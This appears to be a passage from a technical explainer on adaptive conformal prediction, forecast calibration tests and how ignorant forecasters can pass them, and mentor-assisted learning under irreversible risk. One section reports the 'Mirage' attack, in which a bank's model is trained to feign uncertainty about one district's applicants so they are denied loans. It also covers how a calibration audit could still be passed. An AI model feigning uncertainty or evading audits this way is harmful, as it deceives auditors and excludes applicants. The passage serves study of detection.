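| Copies with limited lifetimes, adjusting the interval width | 86.7% | 0.349 | 17 points |

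Much of the improvement came from adjusting the width directly instead of choosing it from past errors. The limited lifetimes hardly changed average coverage, but they improved coverage in the worst period. With a more accurate forecasting model, ordinary conformal prediction had wider intervals and covered 89.6% of the values, compared with 87.5% for the most adaptive method.

### Settling down in stable conditions

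A method with a fixed step size keeps reacting to random variation even when the data distribution stays the same. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) prove in *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes* that when data are drawn independently from one distribution, such a method's coverage repeatedly comes arbitrarily close to both 0% and 100%. With a small step size, it might take an astronomically long time to reach these extremes.

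They instead let the step shrink over time, for example as $\eta_t=t^{-0.6}$. If scores lie between 0 and $B$, the long-run miss rate on any sequence is within

$$\frac{B+\eta_1}{\eta_T T}$$

of the target. If the cases are independent draws from one distribution, the threshold also converges to the correct one, so coverage approaches 90% at each moment as well as on average. (This requires a continuous distribution of scores and a model that settles down.)

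A decaying step has a looser worst-case bound than a fixed one and responds more slowly to late changes. With $B=1$, the miss rate after 10,000 cases is guaranteed to be within 5 percentage points of the target, compared with 0.2 points for a fixed step of 0.05. By then the decaying step has shrunk to about 0.004, so if the right threshold suddenly rose by 0.4, the method could miss more than 110 cases in a row before catching up, compared with nine for the fixed step. Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest raising the step again after a detected shift, and they prove that long-run coverage still holds if resets are rare enough and the step does not shrink too fast.

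On Australian electricity data, the fixed step kept average coverage over 1,000 cases closer to 90% than the decaying step did. Angelopoulos and colleagues attribute this to overcorrection. After several misses in a row, which can happen by chance even with ideal intervals, the fixed-step method returns an unnecessarily wide interval to ensure a hit. Average coverage can therefore look steadier even when the individual intervals are worse.

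### Coverage for each group and at each moment

A hospital that wants 90% coverage in each of several separate groups can run a copy of adaptive conformal inference for each one. The limit of 21 excess misses then applies to each group separately, so 50 groups could have up to 1,050 in total. Overlapping groups, such as women and people over 60, are harder to handle because one patient can belong to several.

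Osbert Bastani and colleagues proposed a method for such cases in 2022. Gibbs and Candès describe it as providing coverage for many subsets of the inputs at once. It also requires the miss rate to approach 10% among the cases that receive any given threshold, a condition similar to calibration. The trivial solution fails this condition because its full sets never miss and its empty sets always do. Gibbs and Candès found that a version of the method without subsets responded slowly to changes because it gives old data too much weight.

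They ran a similar test on their own method with the volatility data, grouping days by working level. Coverage was close to 90% in most groups, which suggests that the method was learning suitable levels and not just compensating for past misses.

Liang and colleagues measure the gap at every moment. Their regret is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}E\Big|P\big(\text{the set covers case } t\mid\text{the past}\big)-(1-\alpha)\Big| .$$

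Because of the absolute value, too much coverage on one day can't cancel too little on another. In the trivial solution, nine of every ten sets have 10 points too much coverage and one has 90 points too little, so the average gap is 18 points even though the long-run miss rate is exactly on target.

To prove useful bounds on this quantity, Liang and colleagues assume that the cases are independent, although their distribution may change. When the score function comes from separate data, their algorithm keeps one threshold for a while and checks whether the recent miss rate has moved too far from the target. If it has, the algorithm starts a new phase. Otherwise, it recalculates the threshold after periods that triple in length each time. With $N$ abrupt changes in $T$ cases, the regret is of order $\sqrt{(N+1)T}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. For three changes in 10,000 cases, the average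 gap is about two percentage points, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. For gradual drift, the average gap grows with the cube root of the drift rate, as in the earlier calculation of the best window. They prove that no method that chooses its thresholds from past scores can improve on these rates by more than logarithmic factors.

The theorem's constants make the algorithm slow to raise an alarm. With a 10% target error rate and the theorem's alarm threshold, it could not raise one in the first 9,840 cases, even if every prediction set missed the true answer. Until then, it would adapt only at its scheduled recalculations. With a lower threshold it would respond sooner, but the theorem does not cover that case.

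### Late, missing and misleading answers

All these methods need the correct answers. Gibbs and Candès designed adaptive conformal inference for settings where the correct answer arrives after each prediction, and in their 2021 paper they left delayed and batched answers as an open problem.

The simplest way to handle a delay is to make each update when its answer arrives. With 20 patients a day and a 30-day wait, the earlier clinic is always waiting for about 600 answers. The same proof allows about 561 excess misses instead of 21, because up to 600 more sets can miss before the first error leads to an update. Over 10,000 patients, the miss rate could reach 15.6%.

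Delay also causes severe overcorrection. If the new scanner makes every set miss, the system misses 623 patients before its sets expand to include all four referrals. Reports of those misses keep arriving after that and push the working level down to about −2.7. The level rises by only 0.0005 per hit, so the sets contain all four referrals for the next 6,000 or so patients, which takes ten months. By the end, the overall miss rate is below 10% again. The developers could stop the level from falling so far, but then the method would no longer have to make up for the earlier misses, and the proof would fail.

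The guarantee covers only cases whose correct answers become known. If half of 1,000 patients never return, at most 71 of the 500 known cases can be misses, but all 500 unknown cases could be. If the clinic instead finds out the correct answer for a randomly chosen tenth of patients and updates the system only on those, the expected number of excess misses among all patients is at most 209. This limit holds only if the choice of patients doesn't depend on how difficult a case looks or what the system predicted.

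The proof still holds if predictions influence the outcomes, because it places no restriction on how each answer arises. But the recorded answer may then no longer be an independent check. If doctors follow the software's suggestion and the clinic records their decision as the correct referral, nearly every set will contain the recorded answer. The working level will rise and the sets will shrink, even though nobody has learned whether the referrals were right.

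Selective feedback can be just as misleading. Suppose a doctor examines a patient only when the set contains all four referrals, and the clinic acts on smaller sets without checking them. The system then receives the correct answer only for sets that must contain it, so its recorded error rate is zero even if every smaller set is wrong.

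## Does a good record show that a forecaster knows what it claims to know?

Adaptive conformal inference keeps its miss rate on target without any information about what produces the data. Similarly, a program with no information about the weather can give calibrated chances of rain whatever the weather does, so that it rains on about 30% of the days to which it gave a 30% chance. A good calibration record therefore doesn't prove knowledge, and most other ways of checking forecasts against outcomes have the same weakness.

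### A Bayesian's view of its own record

Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, asked what a forecaster should expect of its own forecasts. His forecaster is coherent, which means that all its probabilities come from a single distribution $\Pi$ over everything that might happen. Each day it learns whether it rained and works out the chance of rain tomorrow, given all it has learned. An examiner picks test days, deciding about each day before its outcome is known. Among the first $k$ days, let $\pi_k$ be the average forecast on the test days and $p_k$ the share of them on which it rained. Dawid proved that, if the number of test days grows without limit,

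$$\Pi\big(p_k-\pi_k\to 0\big)=1 .$$

If the examiner picks the days with forecasts close to 30%, the forecaster is certain that it will rain on about 30% of them in the long run. The proof treats each forecast as a bet that pays the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for none) minus the forecast. By the forecaster's own probabilities, this payoff is zero on average, so the bets are fair and the average winnings per bet tend to zero.

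Because $\Pi$ is the forecaster's own distribution, the theorem describes only what the forecaster believes. Suppose the temperature exceeds the forecaster's median on 80 of 100 days. The forecaster had given 80 or more such days a chance of less than one in a billion, yet it must remain just as sure that its future forecasts will be calibrated. Dawid points out that correcting the forecasts because of a bad record would be incoherent.

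This troubled Dawid, who thinks nobody should give probability zero to something that may well happen. Joseph Kadane replied in a published comment that coherence only requires beliefs to be consistent with one another, so someone who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day is coherent. Dawid saw no dilemma for statistical software, such as a system for medical diagnosis, because its users can replace it when its record is bad. But they have to check the record, because the system's certainty that it is calibrated is not evidence that it is.

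Oakes (1985) proved in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* that no coherent distribution can be calibrated for every possible sequence of outcomes, as Dawid had suspected. An adversary who knows the forecaster's rule can compute each forecast in advance and set a different probability of rain. In a simple version, it rains whenever the forecast is below 50% and stays dry otherwise, so every forecast is wrong by at least 50 percentage points. This works against any deterministic rule, Bayesian or not.

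### Calibration by coin toss

Oakes's adversary has to know the forecast. If the forecaster tosses a coin to choose between 45% and 55%, the adversary can't know which number comes next, even if it knows the forecaster's method and whole history. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a forecaster that randomises in the right way can be calibrated on any sequence. Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, recalls that journals rejected their paper because the result "cannot be true". It was published in 1998, seven years after their technical report.

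Hart found a short proof in 1995. The forecaster uses $N$ evenly spaced forecasts, such as 5%, 15% and so on up to 95% for $N=10$. If it announces $d$ on $n(d)$ of $T$ days, and it rains on a share $\bar a(d)$ of those days, the calibration score is

$$K_T=\sum_d \frac{n(d)}{T}\,\big|\bar a(d)-d\big| .$$

1. Suppose the forecaster knew the adversary's strategy, including any odds the adversary uses to randomise. It would then know the true chance of rain each day and could announce it, rounded to the nearest allowed forecast. Rounding adds at most $1/(2N)$ to the score.
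2. Even with the true chances, luck makes the frequencies differ a little from the forecasts. This adds at most $\tfrac12\sqrt{N/T}$ on average.
3. If $T\ge N^3$, the two errors add up to at most $1/N$. So for every strategy of the adversary, the forecaster has a reply with an expected score of at most $1/N$.
4. Von Neumann's minimax theorem applies to games with finitely many moves in which both players may randomise. It turns "for every adversary there is a good reply" into "there is one strategy that is good against every adversary".

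With ten allowed forecasts, 1,000 days are enough to guarantee an expected gap of at most ten percentage points. A gap of one point takes a million days. The proof doesn't construct the strategy, but other researchers have found explicit ones.

An easier test only compares the average forecast with the overall frequency of rain. A forecaster can pass it without knowing anything about the weather. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, describe a forecaster that announces 50% on the first day. After that, it announces 100% whenever the sum of its forecasts is below the number of rainy days so far, and 0% whenever the sum is above it. The sum and the number of rainy days always differ by half a day. After 1,000 days, the average forecast is within 0.05 percentage points of the actual frequency of rain, although the forecaster has claimed to be certain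 999 times.

### How good an ignorant record can get

Researchers usually state the error as a total over all $T$ forecasts, which is $T$ times Hart's score. The classical guarantee is of order $T^{2/3}$. *Breaking the $T^{2/3}$ Barrier for Sequential Calibration* (Dagan, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2024) made the first improvement by studying a board game that Mingda Qiao and Gregory Valiant had introduced to prove lower bounds.

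The cells of the board are possible forecasts in ascending order. A plus in a cell means that it has rained too often on days with that forecast, and a minus means that it has rained too rarely. Suppose, as in Hart's proof, that the forecaster knows today's true chance of rain. If that chance is lower than a forecast marked with a plus, announcing that forecast again reduces its excess of rain on average. The forecaster can therefore clear pluses to the right of today's chance and, by the same reasoning, minuses to the left. The total error depends on how many signs an opponent can keep on the board.

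*Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$* (Dai and Fishelson, 2026) gave the first explicit exponent below 2/3. *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* (Ji and Gu, 2026) proved that the known upper bound for a related measure, which treats neighbouring forecasts as nearly the same, is the best possible up to a constant factor. The last column leaves out constants.

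| How the error is measured | Achievable on any sequence | Unavoidable in the worst case | Total error for a million forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each forecast value separately | $T^{0.662942288}$ | $T^{0.54389}$ | between 1,830 and 9,500 |
| Neighbouring values together | $\sqrt T$ | $\sqrt T$ | 1,000 |

Pooling neighbouring forecast values also removes Oakes's obstacle. If it always rains after a forecast of 49.9% and never after 50.1%, each forecast is badly wrong on its own, but the two may be almost right when pooled. Ji and Gu cite a deterministic forecaster with a pooled error of order $\sqrt T$ on every sequence.

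They also report a finding by Qiao and Zheng about fair coins. A forecaster that knows the coin is fair and always announces 50% will be off by about 400 heads, on average, in a million tosses. A forecaster that shifts its forecasts slightly to make up for earlier surpluses can keep its pooled error far smaller, at some power of the logarithm of $T$, the number of tosses. The second forecaster therefore gets the better calibration record, even though its forecasts depart from the true probability.

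To force an error of order $\sqrt T$, Ji and Gu's adversary raises the chance of rain when past forecasts have been too low in total, and lowers it when they have been too high. The forecaster can then make up a shortfall only by forecasting above the true chance on days when rain is already likely, so its high forecasts are visibly too high.

### Other tests fail too

An examiner might hope that a cleverer test would expose the ignorant forecaster. Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, used a minimax theorem to show that if a test never rejects the true probabilities, someone can produce forecasts that pass it on any sequence. Olszewski and Sandroni extended this to tests that may reject at any time, however much data the examiner collects. Each period has two possible outcomes, and a theory gives the probability of the next outcome after every possible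 history. Their theorem has three conditions:

- Whichever theory is true, the test rejects it with probability at most $\varepsilon$.
- The decision to reject depends only on the outcomes so far and the forecasts made along the way. It can't depend on what the theory would have predicted if events had gone differently.
- The forecaster knows the test, or at least the odds with which the examiner will choose among several tests.

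Then, for any $\delta>0$ (with $\varepsilon+\delta\le1$), there is a way of picking a theory at random such that, on every sequence of outcomes,

$$P(\text{the test rejects the chosen theory})\le\varepsilon+\delta .$$

So if experts pass a test with probability at least 95%, someone completely ignorant can pass it with probability as close to 95% as desired. The proof again imagines a game against nature. If a forecaster knew nature's random strategy, it could announce that strategy as its theory and pass with probability at least 95%. The minimax theorem, adapted to an infinite game, then implies that an ignorant forecaster has a single random strategy that does almost as well whatever nature does. Shmaya proved a similar result for tests that may need an infinite record to reach a verdict, with only a technical condition on their form.

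Each condition matters. A test that rejects everybody satisfies the second condition, but it fails experts as well as impostors. No single strategy can pass all tests at once, so an examiner who keeps the choice of test secret may still catch an ignorant forecaster. The theorem can also fail if the examiner knows something about the process. Suppose the chance of rain is never between 40% and 60%. If a coin toss decides whether the chance is 20% every day or 80% every day, the probability of rain on the first day is 50%. No permitted theory gives that forecast, so the forecaster may have no good option.

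### Catching an impostor

The examiner can demand the whole theory in advance, including forecasts for circumstances that may never arise. *A nonmanipulable test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) describes a test of such theories that rarely rejects a true one and that no random choice of theory can reliably pass. A frozen computer program counts as such a theory because an examiner can run it on any history, but a person who can't say today what they would predict next year doesn't have one.

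An examiner can also compare two forecasters. Suppose the chance of rain is 80% after a wet day and 20% after a dry one, so it rains on half of all days. Ann knows this and announces the true chances, while Ben always announces 50%. Both are calibrated. The examiner keeps a score that starts at 1. Each day, she multiplies it by the probability that Ann gave to the actual weather and divides it by the probability that Ben gave. The score typically reaches 100 after about 24 days. Because Ann announces the true chances, Ben has at most a 1% chance of ever leading by a factor of 100, by Ville's inequality.

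Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein showed that a comparison of this kind can identify which of two forecasters knows the true process, unless their forecasts are so similar that the choice hardly matters. Yossi Feinberg and Colin Stewart group days by the pair of forecasts made. If it rains on 80% of the days when Ann said 80% and Ben said 50%, Ann passes and Ben fails. These tests can reveal the expert if there is one. If neither forecaster knows the process, winning shows only that one did better than the other.

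The rivals must also commit to their forecasts before seeing each other's. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) studies a forecaster that sees another's forecast first and is calibrated within each group of days on which the other announced the same number. Suppose Ann says 60% and 40% when the right numbers are 80% and 20%. A copier that knew nothing about weather could learn the right numbers from the record and announce those instead. Its mean squared error would be 0.16, compared with 0.20 for Ann.

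Lance Fortnow and Vohra showed that limits on computing time can also protect the examiner. In one simple test of this kind, the outcomes are binary digits. The test rejects the forecaster if the digits spell out a large number followed by its prime factors in ascending order, and the forecasts made once the number was known gave the digits of those factors a combined probability below 1%. A forecaster that announces the true chances fails at most 1% of the time, because each number has only one correct continuation. But a forecaster that could pass on every such sequence would let anyone factor any large number by drawing digits from its forecasts a few hundred times, and nobody knows a fast way to factor large numbers on an ordinary computer.

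This protection works only if the outcomes contain a hard problem, which daily rainfall presumably does not. It also doesn't protect the calibration test, because Zhang (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Calibration with $O(T^{2/3-\epsilon})$ Error Bound*, gives a calibrated forecaster whose computing time grows only slightly faster than $T^{7/2}$.

### Calibration in every group

Ben's fault also shows up if the examiner looks only at days that follow rain, when 50% is far too low. Multicalibration, which Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, requires calibration within every group in a chosen collection, including groups that overlap. For every group $G$ and every forecast value $v$, it asks that

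$$\Big|E\big[(y-p(x))\,\mathbf 1\{x\in G,\ p(x)=v\}\big]\Big|\le\varepsilon ,$$

where $p(x)$ is the forecast for case $x$ and $y$ is the outcome. The symbol $\mathbf 1$ equals 1 for cases that meet the condition in brackets and 0 for all others.

Outcome indistinguishability, proposed by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues, generalises this. Each real outcome is replaced with an artificial one, drawn with the probability that the forecaster stated, and no test in a chosen collection should be able to tell the two apart. If a test checks whether a case is in $G$, has forecast $v$ and ended in rain, the rates at which real and artificial cases pass differ by exactly the quantity above. Ben fails because real rain tends to follow rain, whereas his artificial rain would fall at random.

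These standards stop a forecaster from ignoring any pattern that the chosen tests can detect. The forecaster can still miss other patterns, and its forecasts for a small group can be badly wrong without exceeding the tolerance. If a group makes up 1% of cases, its forecasts could be off by 50 percentage points and add only 0.005 to the measured error.

An ignorant forecaster can still meet such standards day by day, because Olszewski and Sandroni's theorem covers calibration on any countable list of groups. But it passes on the days after rain only if its average forecast for those days approaches 80%, so it must in effect pick up the pattern. For someone who only needs usable forecasts, that may be enough. *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (2025) makes this precise. Suppose a clinic treats patients whose stated risk is above 10%, and the forecasts are right on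 average both among the treated and among the untreated. Following the forecasts then produces the average benefit they imply, and no other rule based on the forecasts alone has a better worst case.

A forecaster's ignorance matters again when it stops receiving the outcomes. Ann can still forecast from today's weather alone, as long as the weather follows the same patterns. But a forecaster that passed by correcting its past errors can no longer do so, and its record gives no reason to trust its next forecast.

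### Pretending not to know

A forecaster can also claim to know less than it does. *Confidential Guardian* (2025) considers an organisation that feigns uncertainty to deny people a service. A bank might approve loans automatically when its model is confident and turn away other applicants because the model is uncertain about them. A dishonest bank could then exclude one district by making the model report low confidence for its residents, without openly rejecting anyone for living there.

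The paper's attack, called Mirage, does this through training. The model learns normally outside the targeted region. Inside it, the training objective pushes the stated probabilities closer to equal while keeping the right answer slightly ahead. A model that would have given the right answer a probability of 95% might now give it 55%. Its most probable answer is still usually right, so checking its accuracy doesn't reveal the attack.

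A check of calibration can find it, because far more than 55% of these answers are correct. *Confidential Guardian* measures this on a reference dataset by sorting answers into bins of similar confidence:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_b\frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{accuracy}_b-\mathrm{confidence}_b\big| ,$$

where $n_b$ of the $n$ answers fall in bin $b$. The bank may refuse to show anyone its model, and an auditor may suspect that the bank would submit an honest model for the audit and use another for customers. Zero-knowledge proofs address both concerns. Such a proof convinces someone that a calculation is correct without revealing the secret numbers in it. The bank commits to one model by publishing a kind of digital seal, then proves that the sealed model's calibration error is below a public threshold. It can also prove to each applicant that the sealed model produced their result.

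The audit's result depends heavily on the reference data and the threshold. Suppose 50 of 1,000 reference applicants come from the targeted district, and the model gives them 55% confidence but is right about 95% of them. If everyone else's results are perfectly calibrated and fall in other bins, the total error is 0.05 × 0.40, or 0.02. The bank would pass at a threshold of 0.05, and the measured error would be zero if the reference data left the district out. Checking the district separately would expose the 40-point gap, but the auditor has to think to do it. A failed audit doesn't prove bad intent, since calibration can also drift by accident.

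A more careful bank could pass even a separate check. Suppose the bank knows from its data that half the district's applicants have a 98% chance of repaying and the other half have a 42% chance. It trains its model to give all of them the average, 70%, and approves only applicants above 90%. The model is perfectly calibrated in the district, but the bank approves nobody there.

Calibration limits how far stated probabilities can mislead people on average. The bank's 70% is accurate for the district as a whole even though the bank has hidden what it knows about each applicant, so calibration cannot show that the bank is candid. An outsider could expose this by training a rival model that separates good risks from bad, but only with access to the same data.

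## What if a single wrong answer cannot be undone?

A driverless car with a 0.1% risk of a fatal crash on each trip has a good average record but only a 37% chance of completing 1,000 trips. To keep the total risk to 1%, the risk per trip must be about one in 100,000 for 1,000 trips and one in a million for 10,000. A guarantee about long-run averages doesn't limit this total risk. Adaptive conformal inference, with the settings described earlier, can miss 21 times more often than its target allows and still satisfy its guarantee. Later successes can make up for those misses only if none of them is fatal.

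Another reason ordinary online learning is unsuitable is that it learns which actions are bad by trying them. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, illustrate this with a problem they call "Heaven or Hell". One of two actions leads to high reward forever (Heaven) and the other to low reward forever (Hell). The agent (the learning system) can't tell which is which without trying one, and by then the choice is permanent. Whatever strategy it uses, there is a possible version of the problem in which it ends up in Hell with probability at least one half.

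Most guarantees avoid the problem by assuming that someone resets the agent regularly or that it can always return to an earlier state. Others cover only the agent's choices in the situations it actually reaches. By that standard, an agent that has trapped itself in a terrible situation is performing perfectly, because no other action would improve its situation.

### Asking a mentor

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, let the agent ask a mentor what to do before it acts. For each case $x_t$ and action $y_t$, the payoff $\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet. The chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether is the product of these payoffs. If the mentor would choose $\pi(x_t)$, the agent's regret over $T$ cases is

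$$R_T=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t\big(x_t,\pi(x_t)\big)-\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t).$$

The aim is that, as $T$ grows, the total regret and the share of cases on which the agent asks the mentor both approach zero. The agent learns only from the mentor's answers and never sees the payoffs, because in reality we can observe whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was.

To learn anything from those answers, it must be able to apply them to similar cases. Plaut and colleagues call this assumption local generalization. For some number $L$ and all cases $x$ and $x'$,

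$$\big|\mu_t(x,\pi(x))-\mu_t(x,\pi(x'))\big|\le L\,\|x-x'\| .$$

Suppose a hospital pump chooses between a normal and a reduced dose of a drug based on a kidney reading from 0 to 100, and $L$ is 0.01. A dose that is right at one end of the scale could then be certain to kill at the other, but using the mentor's answer for a reading one point away adds at most one percentage point of risk.

Even with this assumption, the first theorem shows that for any agent whose share of questions falls to zero, there are worlds in which the mentor is perfectly safe but the agent's chance of causing a catastrophe approaches 100%. This holds even if the readings are independent draws from a uniform distribution and the agent knows $L$ and every future reading.

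The proof divides the scale into many small sections, and a coin toss in each decides which dose is right. The wrong dose is harmless at the edges of a section and becomes more dangerous towards the middle, as fast as $L$ allows. Since both doses are safe at the edges, knowing the right dose in one section doesn't help identify the right dose in the next.

If the pump treats a million patients and asks 10,000 questions, we can use 20,000 sections. The pump asks no questions in at least half of them, so it can only guess there, and it gives roughly 250,000 wrong doses. Each wrong dose adds a catastrophe risk of only one in 80,000 on average, but together they leave about a 5% chance of avoiding catastrophe.

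The number of sections has to suit the number of questions the pump can ask, because with too few sections it could ask about every one. With a million, each wrong dose would be so nearly harmless that the pump would more likely than not avoid catastrophe even if it always guessed wrong.

### Asking when a case is unfamiliar

The coin tosses produce a mentor policy with no pattern to learn. The positive theorem excludes such policies. It assumes that:

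- the mentor follows one fixed policy and answers before the agent has to act;
- the policy belongs to a class that the agent knows;
- either the class has finite Littlestone dimension, or it has finite VC dimension and the inputs are "smooth", meaning that no set of inputs is more than $1/\sigma$ times as probable as under a fixed reference distribution;
- local generalization holds for some $L$, which the agent need not know;
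- the agent can measure how far a new case is from earlier ones that the mentor answered.

Under these assumptions, regret and the rate of questions both approach zero. The mentor does not have to be the best possible, because the theorem only compares the agent with the mentor. Plaut and colleagues also show that smooth inputs and finite VC dimension are not enough without local generalization.

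Their algorithm runs an ordinary online learner, which proposes an action for each case and occasionally asks the mentor at random to improve its proposals. Before acting on a proposal, the agent looks for an earlier case within a distance $r$ for which the mentor chose the same action. If there is one, it follows the proposal, and if not, it asks. The ordinary learner limits the number of wrong proposals, and the distance check limits the harm each can do. Together they give

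$$R_T\le L\,r\times(\text{number of wrong proposals}).$$

If the learner in the pump makes 50 wrong proposals, $r$ must be 0.02 points on the kidney scale to keep the extra risk of catastrophe to 1%, because 50 × 0.02 × 0.01 is 0.01. When the pump queries the mentor about an unfamiliar case and the mentor confirms its proposal, the kidney reading is more than 0.02 points from every earlier reading with the same answer. At most 5,000 such readings fit on the scale for each dose, so the pump makes at most 10,000 such queries. It makes at most 50 more when its proposal is wrong, plus the random queries. If the dose depended on two such measurements, the limit for confirmed proposals would rise to about 25 million queries per dose.

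The later paper by Plaut and colleagues generalises the method and balances questions against risk differently. The table gives orders of magnitude for a million cases, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

| Measurements per case | Questions (2024) | Extra risk (2024) | Questions (2025) | Extra risk (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 1% | 32,000 | 3% |
| 2 | 251,000 | 6% | 100,000 | 10% |
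| 10 | 720,000 | 52% | 534,000 | 53% |

The 3% leaves out factors in the bounds on risk. One of them, $\log T$, is about 14 here and could raise the figure to more than 40%. With ten measurements, the 2025 agent would still ask about 39% of a billion cases. The theorems therefore show that an agent can eventually become both safe and self-sufficient, but they guarantee little at realistic scales. Plaut and colleagues suggest that starting with a set of recorded examples could considerably reduce the number of questions.

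Local generalization is also a demanding assumption near a boundary. If the normal dose were safe at a reading of 60 and deadly at 59.9, the assumption would fail for any moderate $L$. Plaut and colleagues discuss a similar case where the cancer risk of a spot on an X-ray rises abruptly above 3 mm. They reply that a better encoding would place 3 mm and 3.1 mm far apart. The agent needs only the distances, not the encoding, but they concede that measuring these distances perfectly is like having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs. Fang and colleagues showed that such detectors cannot be learned in general.

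### Earning rewards without resets

An agent that only avoids catastrophe may achieve nothing else. The 2025 paper therefore adds a reward between 0 and 1 at each step and lets actions determine which situations come next, with no resets. It defines regret as the total reward the mentor would have earned from the same starting point minus the agent's total. This measure now correctly assigns a regret of about $T$ to an agent that goes to Hell while the mentor goes to Heaven.

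The same algorithm works without modification. If an agent's total extra risk of catastrophe is at most $\rho$ for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization, its lost reward is at most

$$(T+1)\,\rho .$$

Roughly, the proof treats any departure from the situations the mentor would have reached as a possible catastrophe. If the total chance of such a departure is 1%, the agent loses at most about 10,000 of a possible million units of reward. Because $\rho$ approaches zero as $T$ grows, so does the average loss per step. For this result, local generalization must also hold for the effects of actions. When the agent borrows the mentor's answer from a similar situation, the probabilities of what happens next must be similar too.

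Plaut and colleagues believe this is the first such guarantee for an unlimited number of possible situations. Earlier results with a mentor assumed a finite number of situations, so the agent could eventually ask the mentor about each one.

### Preparing for the worst plausible world

A Bayesian agent doesn't need a measure of similarity if it has a list of possible worlds. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020), each world model gives the probabilities of the agent's observations and rewards after any history of actions. The agent selects the models that are currently most probable, taking just enough for their combined probability to exceed $\beta$. It then chooses the plan with the highest worst-case expected reward across those models.

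Suppose three models have probabilities of 90%, 8% and 2%. A bold plan earns 0.9 under the first model and nothing under the second, while a cautious plan earns 0.6 and 0.5. With $\beta=0.85$, the agent considers only the first model and chooses the bold plan. With $\beta=0.95$, it considers the first two and chooses the cautious plan.

Such an agent would rarely explore, so it sometimes lets a mentor choose the next action. It defers when the mentor would earn sufficiently more under a randomly drawn world model and mentor model, or when every plan has a worst-case value of zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's expected future reward eventually at least matches the mentor's and that the probability of deferring approaches zero.

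Their safety theorem concerns any event $E$ that has never happened and that a program of limited complexity could recognise. Nobody has to tell the agent which event to avoid. The probability that the agent ever causes $E$ for the first time by its own choice is at most

$$\frac{1-\beta}{w(\mu_E)} .$$

Here $\mu_E$ is a twin of the true world that behaves identically until $E$ happens and gives no reward after that, and $w(\mu_E)$ is its prior probability. As in the two-worlds argument, no evidence can distinguish the true world from its twin until $E$ happens, so the ratio of the agent's belief in the twin to its belief in the true world stays the same. While the twin is among the models considered, any action that would cause $E$ has a worst case of zero, so the agent chooses another action or defers.

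If the twin has a prior probability of one in a million, limiting the risk to 1% requires $\beta=0.99999999$. Cohen and Hutter point out that letting the mentor choose the actions for a period before the agent starts could raise the probability of the true model, and with it that of the twin. But they give no limit on how long the agent takes to match the mentor, because in a fully general world the agent may fall into a trap before it has learned enough. The theorem applies equally to disasters and unprecedented successes, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably leave both to the mentor.

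### Copying the mentor

The pessimistic agent still tries to get more reward than its mentor. In one example, the mentor chooses heads or tails with equal probability, although heads gives a reward of 1 and tails only 1/2. The agent learns to choose heads more than half the time, however large $\beta$ is. That is an improvement here, but it means the agent may behave in ways the mentor never would have.

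Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, instead have the agent imitate a demonstrator. The agent keeps the most probable models of the demonstrator's policy and takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to it. The rest of the time, it asks the demonstrator. If one model assigns 80% to the normal dose and 20% to the reduced dose, and another assigns 60% and 40%, the agent chooses the normal dose 60% of the time and the reduced dose 20% of the time, and asks the remaining 20% of the time.

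Let $w$ be the prior probability of the demonstrator's true policy, $A$ the number of actions, and $\theta_t$ the probability of asking at step $t$. A parameter $\alpha$ decides which models count: each must have at least $\alpha$ times the combined probability of itself and all the models ranked above it. The true policy always stays among them with probability at least $1-\alpha/w$, and

$$E\Big[\sum_{t}\theta_t^3\Big]\le\frac{A}{\alpha^{3}}\Big(\frac{24}{w}+12\Big).$$

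Questions may continue forever under this bound, but they must become rare. For example, $\theta_t$ could fall as $1/\sqrt t$, giving about 2,000 questions in a million steps.

Cohen and colleagues tested the method on a simulated travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. There were 531,441 possible policies, and clients quit if the recommendations clearly failed to match their tastes. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the imitator asked 487 times on average and no client quit. Clients wanted a recommendation on only about three eighths of the steps, so it asked on about 4% of the steps that required a decision. The theorem's guarantee is far weaker than this result, since its bound is about $2\times10^{50}$ with equal prior probabilities and the $\alpha$ they used, $10^{-14}$.

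Their main result is that events that would be very unlikely with the demonstrator in charge remain unlikely with the imitator in charge. This is the right kind of guarantee for irreparable harm, because it needs no limit on how bad an event can be. But the bound is extremely loose. With two actions, a prior probability of 50% for the true policy, $\alpha=0.05$ and only 100 steps, the bound is informative only for events with a probability below about $10^{-920}$ under the demonstrator. Even then, there is up to a 10% chance that the imitator drops the true policy from its list, in which case the bound no longer holds.

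Both Bayesian methods require the truth to be among the models considered. Cohen and Hutter can make their class of models large enough to include every world a computer program could simulate, but then the calculations become intractable. Cohen and colleagues say a perfect model of the demonstrator is unrealistic in many contexts and leave approximate models to later work.

### A mentor who is available and still right

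All these guarantees are relative to the performance of the agent's mentor. If the mentor has a 0.01% chance of catastrophe per case, the chance of getting through 10,000 cases without one is only 37%, and an agent with no regret does no better. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid applications that have no mentor who is almost always safe.

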